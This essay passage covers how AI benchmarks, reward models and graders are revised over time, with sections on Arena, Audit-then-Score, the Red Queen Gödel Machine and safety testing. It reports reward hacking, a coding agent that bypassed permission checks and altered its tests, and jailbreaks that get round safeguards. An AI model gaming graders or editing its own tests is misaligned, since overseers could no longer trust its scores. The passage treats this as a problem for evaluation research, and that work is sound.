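NAEP has sometimes had to stop comparing new scores with old ones. In 2005 it raised algebra's share of the 12th-grade mathematics test from 25% to 35% and halved the share for number properties and operations to 10%. It judged these changes too large to continue the old trend line, so it started a new one and changed the scale from 0–500 to 0–300, which made accidental comparisons less likely. After another revision in 2009, a study compared the two versions and NAEP kept the trend line. The National Academies also describe a compromise, which is to run the old and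 new trend lines together for a few rounds before ending the old one. Comparisons within the overlap are sound, but comparing scores from before it with scores from after it is more doubtful.

Chester Finn, a senior Education Department official at the time of the 1986 anomaly, described a later dispute over NAEP's reading framework in an interview that Loveless quotes. Board members disagreed about how radically to change the test, partly because a large change threatened to end a trend line going back decades. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) favours small, continual revisions, which make each version easy to compare with the one before. But many small changes can add up to a different test, so someone still has to check comparisons between versions many years apart.

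When a company withdraws an old AI model, nobody can give it new questions, which makes linking benchmarks difficult in a way that linking school tests isn't. Evaluators can still re-mark the model's stored answers and use its marks on each anchor item to compare it with later models, but they can do neither if the leaderboard kept only total scores.

Access can be a problem even before a model disappears. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model before Anthropic withdrew it. They also couldn't readily tell whether they had the full model or a lesser version under the same name. Anyone who linked old and new benchmark scores by treating such results as coming from one model could misjudge the difficulty of a whole benchmark.

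If the original models are gone, an owner can compare old and new models through a chain of others, each available at the same time as the next. Each step adds error. If the errors are independent and two points each, four steps produce an error of about four points (2 × √4). Errors that always go in the same direction add up faster. Including open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, avoids some of this because testers can rerun them years later. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, so they provide the least information about the hardest new items.

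## Do benchmarks that renew themselves remove the need for someone to update them?

A *dynamic benchmark* adds or replaces questions on a schedule or by a rule, so nobody has to choose each new one by hand. It can stay fresh even if its owner hasn't noticed that the old questions have leaked or become too easy. But someone still has to write the rule, and can usually change it later. The main designs differ in where new material comes from and what the owner still decides.

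| Design | What brings in new material | What the owner still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that defeat models (Dynabench) | A person finds a question that a current model gets wrong | Which model to use, and whether the writer's answer is right |
| Recent questions (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, refreshed versions of SWE-bench) | New competition problems or bug reports appear | Which sources to use, and how recent a question must be |
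| Generated questions | A program runs | What the program can produce |
| Disputed answers (Audit-then-Score) | A model under test challenges the answer key | Who rules on the challenge |
| User votes (Arena) | A user types a request and picks the better answer | Which votes count, and how they become a score |

### Questions that defeat current models

Dynabench (2021) had people write questions that current models got wrong, and repeated this as models improved. *Agent Island* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid saturation and applies a similar idea to games between models. Better opponents make these games harder without anyone writing new questions.

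Dynabench is now mainly of historical interest, but its filter, which selects questions that models get wrong, is still used. Humanity's Last Exam applied it once to build a fixed test, and some of the questions that passed had wrong answer keys.

The filter is also unfair to the model it uses. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If the writers keep only the questions the first model gets wrong, that model will score 0% and the second will still score 80%. Using several models as the filter reduces this problem, but the owner has to choose them.

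### Questions newer than the model

A developer can't train a model on a question that doesn't exist yet. LiveBench therefore adds problems every month from recent programming, mathematics and reasoning challenges, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). LiveCodeBench also builds its questions from recent web data, as *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) explains.

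*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) credits LiveBench with showing that regular updates slow leakage. But these updates haven't stopped the leading models from getting similar scores. LiveBench's top models were almost tied at about 79% in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis has dropped LiveCodeBench from its index.

Testing only on new problems also makes scores less precise. Suppose a benchmark gains 50 problems a month. After a year it has 600, enough to measure a score of 70% to within about four points. But if the newest model's training data ends two months before the test, only the last 100 problems are certain to be new to it, and the margin grows to nine points. A fair comparison has to use those 100 problems for the older models too.

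Some versions of SWE-bench continually collect software issues reported after models' training cutoffs. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) finds these versions hard to sustain because repeated human checking is prohibitively expensive and automated construction can't guarantee good tasks. It recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and refreshed ones for judging the newest models. Reviewers found many faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so adding unchecked tasks every month could easily replace contamination with broken tests. Using recent issues also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix during the test.

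The difficulty of the questions can also change from month to month, so the owner still has to put scores from different months on a common scale. They can rerun older models on the new questions or repeat some questions, called an anchor set, each month. The anchor set has to stay secret because it reuses old questions, which this kind of benchmark exists to replace.

### Questions from a program

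Programs can produce new questions faster than people can. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gives the examples of AntiLeakBench, which builds questions from updated facts on the internet, and CoreEval, which replaces outdated facts in existing questions.

In computer security, self-renewing benchmarks are still partly a proposal. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests generating tasks at regular intervals from public databases of software vulnerabilities. It compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Automation isn't enough for such an index, because statisticians have to decide what belongs in the basket and how much each item should count. Similarly, a task generator that draws on a vulnerability database will miss any new kind of attack until someone has recorded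 it and the generator can turn it into a task.

New questions of the same kind can also become easy to train for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that developers' methods gradually become specialised to a popular benchmark, even if everyone acts in good faith. A program could keep generating new three-digit multiplications, but a model trained on a million of them would do well without getting better at algebra.

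An owner can also automate the rule for combining benchmark scores. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* proposes giving a benchmark less weight as the leading models' scores on it converge, so that nobody has to retire it by hand. According to the paper, this should also suppress contaminated benchmarks. That should work if all the leading models have memorised the answers. If only one has, its score will rise above the others, so the benchmark will seem to separate models well and the rule may give that benchmark more weight.

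### Renewing the answer key

*Audit-then-Score*, a method from March 2026, allows a benchmark's answer key to improve while its questions stay the same. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 944 sentences from research reports written by AI models. An AI fact-checker has to decide whether the scientific literature supports each sentence. Checking one sentence can take an expert hours, so any answer key is likely to contain mistakes.

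To find out how many, Huang and colleagues hid sentences with known answers among the rest. Most were real sentences with a planted error, for example swapping the findings attributed to two papers. PhD students working alone on reports in their own specialities judged only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly.

Audit-then-Score then improves the key like this:

1. A fact-checking system, the *challenger*, judges every sentence in the current version.
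2. Where it disagrees with the answer key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An *auditor*, who can be a person or another AI system, compares this evidence with the reasons recorded for the existing answer and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then does the challenger receive a score, based on the new version.

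In the study, the experts acted as auditors and faced a stronger challenger in each round. The table covers the 621 sentences in the main test set.

| Round | Challenger | Expert accuracy on hidden sentences | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
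| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 contained planted errors, so anyone who marked every sentence as unsupported would have scored about 84%. The rise in scores is therefore good evidence that experts became better at catching errors, but weaker evidence about how often they rejected true sentences.

Seeing the same sentences again in every round may also have helped the experts, but probably not much. In the first audit they corrected their verdicts on 22.4% of the hidden sentences, and the challenger was right about every one of these. No expert found the mistake when both the expert and the challenger had been wrong. The challenger misled an expert on 2.8% of the sentences.

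### Can a model write its own exam?

The obvious objection to Audit-then-Score is that the model under test helps decide the right answers. Suppose a challenger agrees with the key on 70 of 100 sentences and disputes the other 30. If the auditor accepts 12 of its challenges, its score rises from 70 to 82. The auditor considers only the sentences on which the challenger disagreed with the key, so no ruling can lower the challenger's score in that round, and any mistakes the challenger shares with the key remain.

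Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, which was the challenger in the last two rounds. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 on the finished benchmark, while the best competing system scored 69.1%. Some of this lead may exist because its challenges helped shape the answer key. But SmolAgents had also been a challenger and scored only 68.8%. No competitor did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden sentences either, and the answers to those didn't depend on any challenger.

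Huang and colleagues warn that updates could "subtly tune the benchmark" to the habits of the challenger and the auditors. Their upkeep rules require archived versions, a changelog of accepted revisions, and a version number with every score. They keep the hidden sentences as a check on quality, and a new challenger must beat the current benchmark on those sentences before its objections trigger an audit. Experts must also re-audit the benchmark once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, or about 47 of the 944.

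These human checks matter because AI auditors are meant to do most of the later work, and an auditor may make the same mistakes as a challenger. The owner also has to decide how much auditing to pay for. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing a quarter of the disputes, accuracy after the last round was 76.2%, compared with 89.5% for three quarters and 90.9% for all. As a further safeguard, the owner could let several competing models challenge the key before scoring any of them.

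### Letting the public vote

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, leaves both the questions and the marking to its users. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which resembles the Rasch formula but has an opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. On the usual scale, borrowed from the Elo ratings used in chess:

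P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 51.6%. By 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users.

Because both models answer the same request, a hard request doesn't put either at a disadvantage. But a change in the mix of requests can change the ranking, for example by favouring models that are good at programming. The operator influences this mix. Arena had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into contests between two models, and on 12 May 2026 it began counting the votes from these contests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they involve more programming and harder requests. Arena also found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had answered earlier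 in the chat. It added a correction for each bias.

Corrections like these go back to at least 2024, when LMSYS (2024), which then ran the ranking, began to adjust for the length and formatting of answers. Without this adjustment, a model could gain votes by using headings and bold text. But the operator has to decide which of the voters' preferences are biases and which are good reasons to like an answer.

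Arena also ranks agents using signals from users' sessions. One of these, *steerability*, used to measure how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16, while another makes two and fixes one. The first would have scored 80% and the second 50%, although the second was wrong far less often. On 30 September 2026, Arena began to give credit for getting things right the first time. It expected this to help the newest leading models, which need fewer corrections. The change was justified, but Arena's owner had to decide to make it, because collecting more votes would not have changed how the signal was calculated.

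### Who gets to practise on a live ranking?

The most serious dispute over Arena concerns developers' access to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

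Arena replied that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It estimated that privately testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points to a developer's score, and said this benefit would disappear as new votes came in. The estimate is plausible, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly six points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would be overrated by about 14 points. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 such versions would be overrated by about 22 points.

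New votes remove this luck, but not a real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters. Arena considers private testing beneficial because it helps companies find their best model, but that is true only if the voters want what other users need. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned to human preferences, and Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version to the ranking and promised stricter policies.

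The two sides' estimates of how much data open models received are closer than their argument suggests. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% because it left out models that have public weights but aren't fully open source. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for the other open models, a total of 38.6%, while Arena's figure is 40.9%. But Google and OpenAI alone received an estimated 39.6% of the data, slightly more than 124 open models combined.

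How much this data helps is less clear. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't measure how many points the data adds in the live ranking.

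Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, clearly met only one of the five recommendations that Singh and colleagues had made a year earlier.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every result, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the results of private tests |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
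| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | Arena can retire models for several reasons, with no rule about equal rates |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This addresses lucky scores, but not some developers getting more practice than others. Arena weights votes so that extra contests for leading models don't bias the ratings, but those models' developers still get more data because they can see the requests sent to their servers.

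Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check many of the calculations. They can't check the private tests in the same way. Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, and IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) lists AI developers among its customers.

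Renewal has shifted the owner's discretion from choosing questions to setting the rules for private testing, sampling and counting votes. A sceptic can read the questions in a fixed public test, but checking Arena requires records of private tests that only Arena and the developers have. None of this proves that Arena favours its customers.

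## Can a grader be revised while a system is being optimised against it?

A grader can change during optimisation, as long as something else stays fixed to show whether the new grader is better than the old one. This is harder than revising a public benchmark because a leaderboard usually scores a finished model, while a training run may use its grader thousands of times and adjust the model after each batch of answers. Training will therefore uncover errors in the grader that an ordinary test-taker never would.

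### Why neither extreme works

Many graders used in training are AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then changes the language model so that the reward model gives it higher scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that if the reward model stays fixed, the scores it gives almost always rise, but real quality doesn't keep pace. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews evidence that the answers get worse beyond a certain point. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

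Rubrics have the same weakness. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which models fooled the judge with long evaluations of their own work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects such tricks by grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores grows during training, that suggests the model is learning to exploit the weaker judge. A constant gap of five points would not, because the stronger judge may simply be stricter.

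If a grader can change at any moment, scores from before and after a change may not be comparable. Suppose a search keeps a version that scored 80 with a lenient grader, then switches to a strict one. The search will reject a better version that scores 75 with the strict grader, because it is still comparing against the old 80. If the grader also learns from the system's own output, it can come to favour that output, and scores can rise without the work improving.

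### Retraining the grader between rounds

A common compromise is to stop occasionally, collect new preferences on the model's latest answers, train a new reward model and start optimising again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds and in most cases repeated the experiment eight times. They trained a small language model against even smaller reward models. A much larger "gold" reward model was used in place of people to supply the preferences and to measure whether the answers had really improved.

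In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened if each round restarted from the original model. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

Reward models performed best when trained on the preferences from every round so far. They did worse when trained on only the latest preferences, or on a mix of old and new preferences no larger than one round's data, so the amount of data seems to matter.

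Restarting mattered because a better grader didn't undo the damage from the old one. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A company that finds a flaw in its grader may therefore have to go back to an earlier model as well as fix the grader.

The gold model never changed in these experiments. They show that a retrained grader can get closer to a fixed standard, but they didn't test what happens when people's standards change too.

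### Rubrics that change at every step

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised the grader much more often. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. Before training, another model searched the web and wrote a permanent set of criteria for each question. At every training step, it compared several of the trained model's answers and added new criteria. Some rewarded strengths the existing list had missed, and others penalised tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

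The system kept the list short by dropping any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and keeping those that separated the answers best. Dropping such a criterion doesn't affect training at that step, because this kind of training compares answers to the same question with one another. But if every answer uses the same trick, they all score the same on the criterion against it, so that criterion is dropped too and stays off the list unless the rubric-writing model generates it again.

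The trained model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. Revising the rubrics accounted for only a small part of this gain. Without the added criteria, the average was at most two points lower, though the gap was widening as training went on. The quality of the starting criteria mattered about as much. In a shorter run with fixed rubrics, training with a single general rubric barely changed the score, from 54.7 to 54.8, while criteria based on a web search raised it to 56.7.

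We can trust these comparisons more than the training scores because people wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, and training didn't change those rubrics. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

Some methods reduce the need for revision. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the model can't be optimised against the complete list.

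### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The most explicit rules for replacing a grader are in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a search method that Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

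The method leaves the underlying AI model alone and edits the prompts, tools and code around it. Each version in the search contains a worker, such as a paper-writing agent, a grader that reviews the work, and an agent that can edit both. The search has four steps:

1. It freezes one grader for a period called an *epoch*. This grader marks all the workers.
2. During the epoch, the search also produces new graders. It tests these challengers on an anchor set, for example research papers with known decisions to accept or reject them.
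3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the current grader if it has a higher score on the anchor set. In a tie, the current grader stays.
4. After a replacement, the search deletes every score that depended on the old grader. It keeps other scores, such as the results of program tests, and it can keep the work itself for the new grader to mark.

Deleting the old scores is necessary because scores from two different graders shouldn't be averaged together. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in, outdated evidence built up, replacements stopped, and the search kept returning to the same versions.

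The search compares graders by a cautious estimate that allows for luck, the 5th percentile of the range of plausible scores. A current grader that got 75 of 100 anchor items right has an estimate of about 67%. A challenger that got five out of five right has an estimate of only 61%, so it can't replace the current grader yet.

### What the guarantee covers

Let Q be a grader's exact score on the anchor set, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. If the new grader has the highest estimate, then:

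- Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η
- estimate(new) ≥ estimate(old)
- estimate(old) ≥ Q(old) − η

Together these give Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η. If η is three points, an old grader with a true score of 80% and a challenger with a true score of 74% could both be measured at 77%. A replacement can therefore lower the grader's true score by at most six points. If the search tests every grader on the whole anchor set, η is zero and every replacement raises Q. With 100 equally weighted items, there can then be at most 100 replacements.

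The guarantee covers agreement with the anchor labels, not good judgement itself. It also gets weaker if the replacement rule changes. In the paper-writing and DeepSWE experiments, the rule gave a new grader some credit for rejecting work that the previous grader had accepted. This work formed a new pool after each replacement, so the guarantee needs a further allowance for the change in the pool. The credit also means that a new grader can replace the previous one despite being less accurate on the anchor set.

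Iacob and colleagues added the pool because the reviewer from the fixed-grader search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Their final reviewer accepted both at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but it was 80% accurate on papers with known decisions, compared with 84% for earlier reviewers from the same search. The rule treated every paper in the pool as deserving rejection, although no human expert had read any of them.

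Replacing a grader also costs money because the new one has to mark old work again. The search limits this cost by spacing its checkpoints increasingly far apart. If each checkpoint comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, and the whole budget is B evaluations, the search re-marks at most ρB/(ρ − 1) records, or 2B when ρ = 2. The main experiments had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations would re-mark at most 16,383 records, within the bound of 24,576. Re-marking everything after each evaluation could mean marking about 75 million records.

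The drawback of doubling is that later graders stay in place longer. If a worker finds a way to fool the grader just after the checkpoint at 4,096, the search can't replace that grader until 8,192.

### Did revising the grader help?

Iacob and colleagues compared their method with a similar search whose graders never change.

| Task | Fixed grader | Red Queen Gödel Machine | What scored the final result |
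|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | Program tests |
| Polyglot (166 programming tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | Program tests |
| Making a simulated robot jump | 31 cm on average | 37 cm on average | The simulator |
| Writing research papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing mathematical proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

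The programming results are the most objective, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE the new method solved 23 tasks and the fixed-grader search solved 21, a difference that could easily be chance. On Polyglot the difference was three tasks out of 166, although the new method needed less computing. In both cases the new method kept the program tests and added an AI code reviewer that could change, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of revising a grader from the benefit of adding one.

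The code reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, but the winning programmer appeared after only three of those replacements. Every listed reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last was much stricter, but it also rejected about two thirds of the patches that passed. Working on the reviewer may have helped indirectly, since 83% of the accepted code changes either affected code shared by the programmer and reviewer or changed both roles.

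The robot experiment changed the tasks instead of the grader. It searched for programs that teach a simulated robot to walk, adding obstacles on a schedule that the researchers had set in advance. The final test was jumping, which had not been a task during the search. All five searches with the schedule produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five without it. This is evidence that planned changes to the tasks can help, but it doesn't show that replacing a learned grader works.

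The gain in paper writing is large, but only AI reviewers judged it. One of the four reviewers came from the new search. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates would be about 44% against 26%, so its bias doesn't explain the result. But the writers and all four reviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.5, and may share its biases, so this is not the independent audit that Chen and colleagues ask for. For proofs, leaving out the new search's own grader narrows its lead, with scores of 4.03 against 3.60. A hand-designed proof-writing system scored 4.08.

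The best evidence for replacing graders is that, when the reviewer was fixed, the paper writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer guide any improvement. The benefit was less clear in the proof experiments. Graders from the full method exactly matched human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% in a control where the grader that guided the search stayed fixed, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

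### Telling improvement from evaluator drift

Scores in this kind of search often drop when a stricter grader takes over, even though the workers haven't changed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues, uses the term *evaluator drift* for changes in the criteria that a system uses to judge its own updates. Its remedy, as with a revised benchmark, is to score saved versions of the system with both the old and the new grader under the same conditions.

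| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70% | 58% |
| Version 2 | 82% | 61% |

Both graders score version 2 higher, the old one by 12 points and the new one by three, but a log of the search would show a score of 70% followed by 61%, as if the system had got worse. Version 2 may have learned to exploit the old grader, or the new grader may be missing a real improvement. The four scores aren't enough to tell which, so the versions also need to be compared using a reference that neither grader influenced, such as fresh human judgements.

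A grader that never changes can also bias a search toward harmful updates. Gong and colleagues give an example with two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random would give an average of 20%. A grader that always scores the second update higher, perhaps because that update finishes more tasks, raises the rate by ten points. Researchers can measure this effect only if they keep the rejected updates as well as the accepted ones.

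The fixed reference also becomes outdated, for example if a coding agent that once bypassed permission checks learns to alter its tests instead. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend adding new tests while keeping the old references for comparison. They list how to evaluate safety when the judge changes as an open problem, including how independent the judge must be from the system it judges.

### Changing the grader without an answer key

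The Red Queen Gödel Machine needs an anchor set with known answers, which many everyday tasks don't have. In *Verify by Doing* (November 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues let both the worker and the grader change during a single task without an answer key. They kept the task's requirements, the permissions and the rules for accepting changes fixed.

The grader uses tools to inspect the actual result. For example, at first it checked only the labels and headers in a budget spreadsheet, but a revised version read the cells and recalculated the totals. A reviewer with fixed instructions decides whether to adopt a revised grader by comparing the old and new graders' reports on the same pieces of work. The reviewer compares them twice, reversing the order the second time, and the new grader has to win both times. A revised worker has to win with its own fresh output, so it gets no credit if the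 new grader finds that an older piece of work was good.

The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, and on a banking test. For GDPval, a test of professional documents, it gives the average mark.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no changes | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, adapted to work without labels | 33.7% | 41.2% | 80.1% |
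| Verify by Doing with a frozen grader | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

The second row removes the anchor labels on which the Red Queen Gödel Machine's guarantee depends, so it isn't a fair test of that method. The comparison with a frozen grader is more useful. Letting the grader change added 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs, though the gain appeared on all three tests. Lin and colleagues also gave the original and final graders the same six outputs for each AutomationBench task. The final grader's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often, and because the outputs were identical, this gain can only have come from better grading.

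In the last row, real feedback still helped more than a better guess at the right answer. The worker, the grader and the reviewer all ran on the same model, so they could share a misunderstanding that the fixed rules wouldn't catch. In one finance task, the grader mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output.

### Who updates the anchor set?

In both systems, people made choices that the search could not change. Iacob and colleagues chose the labelled examples, the cautious percentile, the timing of the checkpoints and the credit for rejecting earlier work. Lin and colleagues wrote the reviewer's instructions and required it to agree with itself twice. The systems can replace their graders, but they have no procedure for detecting a mistake in these choices.

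An anchor set can contain wrong answers and become less reliable with reuse. Suppose 20 graders, each right 80% of the time on new papers, are tested on the same 100-item anchor set. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% by luck. Testing them on every item removes the uncertainty about Q but doesn't show whether a high Q will carry over to other papers.

Anchor labels also become outdated. The graders that reviewed papers learned from decisions about human-written papers, but the search used them to judge AI-written ones, which may have different faults. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak anchor lets graders drift and that even a good one limits them to the standard of acceptability in its labels. They responded by rewarding graders for rejecting work that earlier graders had accepted, but people had to choose that rule too.

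A system could let challengers dispute the anchor labels, as Audit-then-Score does with its answer key, but then someone has to choose the auditor and decide when the auditor is wrong. If another automated judge does this, someone has to choose and check that judge too. The chain ends when a person or institution outside the search can look at new evidence and change the labels. Gong and colleagues similarly say that approval of a new grader must stay with "an authority that the proposed update cannot itself modify or replace".

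Changing the anchor set partway through a search would be more disruptive than replacing a grader. The current grader holds its place because of its score on the old labels, so new labels would mean retesting it and all its challengers, which might show that an earlier replacement was a mistake. Changing the labels between searches and retesting the saved graders on the new ones is simpler. In a published experiment, the same researchers can reasonably choose the labels, run the search and report the results, because readers can see what they chose. A company that trains a model against its own private anchor set has the same power, but outsiders may never learn that the labels changed.

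## How should safety tests change when threats change?

An outdated test of general ability leaves people unable to tell which model is best. An outdated safety test can do more harm, because a good result may lead a company to release a dangerous model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but all the models in the comparison did worse under *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The ratings were correct for ordinary use, which was all they covered, but a buyer worried about attackers could easily have misread them.

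### What a good result proves

Some safety tests measure harmful behaviour, such as how often a model agrees to write a scam letter. Others try to rule out a dangerous ability. For these, the tester picks a task that any model with the ability should manage, so a model that fails probably lacks it. An agent that can't finish a one-day programming job, for example, almost certainly can't run a month-long research project by itself. Success is much weaker evidence, because an agent that finishes the job may still be unable to run the project.

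| | Test of harmful behaviour | Rule-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring result | The model behaves safely | The model fails the task |
| When models improve | Scores may bunch near the top | Models pass, and the test no longer reassures anyone |
| When the threat changes | Models may still pass, though a new attack works on them | Models may still fail, though they can now cause the same harm another way |

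When better models can complete the tasks in a rule-out test, the test visibly stops working, but a change in the threat is harder to notice. Suppose a model fails a hacking task, and six months later somebody releases a tool that lets the same model finish it. The old result stays in the company's records, but it no longer shows that the model is harmless.

### After the rule-out tests

Once models pass the tasks once used to rule out an ability, developers have to rely on less direct evidence. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) includes a preliminary assessment by METR of the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also used what it knew about earlier models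 and their rate of progress.

METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a third tested conceptual reasoning.

This evidence is inconclusive because a model that scores near the top of most of the 212 benchmarks could exceed what they measure by a little or a lot. The assessment also depended heavily on Anthropic, which supplied most of the evidence and could edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final wording and took no payment.

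METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined more directly how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge for themselves which is best.

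Assessments like these can respond quickly to a new threat because the assessors can ask different questions each time. But two assessments may not use the same standard, so a company that promised to act when a test score crossed a threshold now has to decide what counts as crossing it.

### AILuminate adds attacks and rotates its prompts

MLCommons released AILuminate 1.0 in December 2024, after a trial version, 0.5. Version 1.0 has about 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice, hides those used for the official test and keeps others in reserve. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the grader.

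The grader combines several open safety models, which MLCommons fine-tuned to recognise answers that break its guidelines. MLCommons then compares how often the tested model breaks the guidelines with how often a group of reference models does. These are among the safest openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters.

With this comparison, a grade can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and the reference models do so 2% of the time, so the model fails half as often as the reference. If MLCommons switched to reference models that fail 0.5% of the time, the same model would fail twice as often as the reference. A relative standard can keep up with the field, but if a new attack doubled every model's failure rate, including that of the reference models, the comparison would not change.

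MLCommons responded to jailbreaks by building a second benchmark beside the first. By June 2026 it had a version 0.5 draft covering text prompts and prompts that combine text with images. MLCommons kept the hazard categories and grading method and added attacks, so the drop in a model's safety score measures the effect of the attacks. This is a sensible way to add a threat without losing the old scores, as long as the grader is as accurate on answers to jailbreaks as on answers to ordinary prompts.

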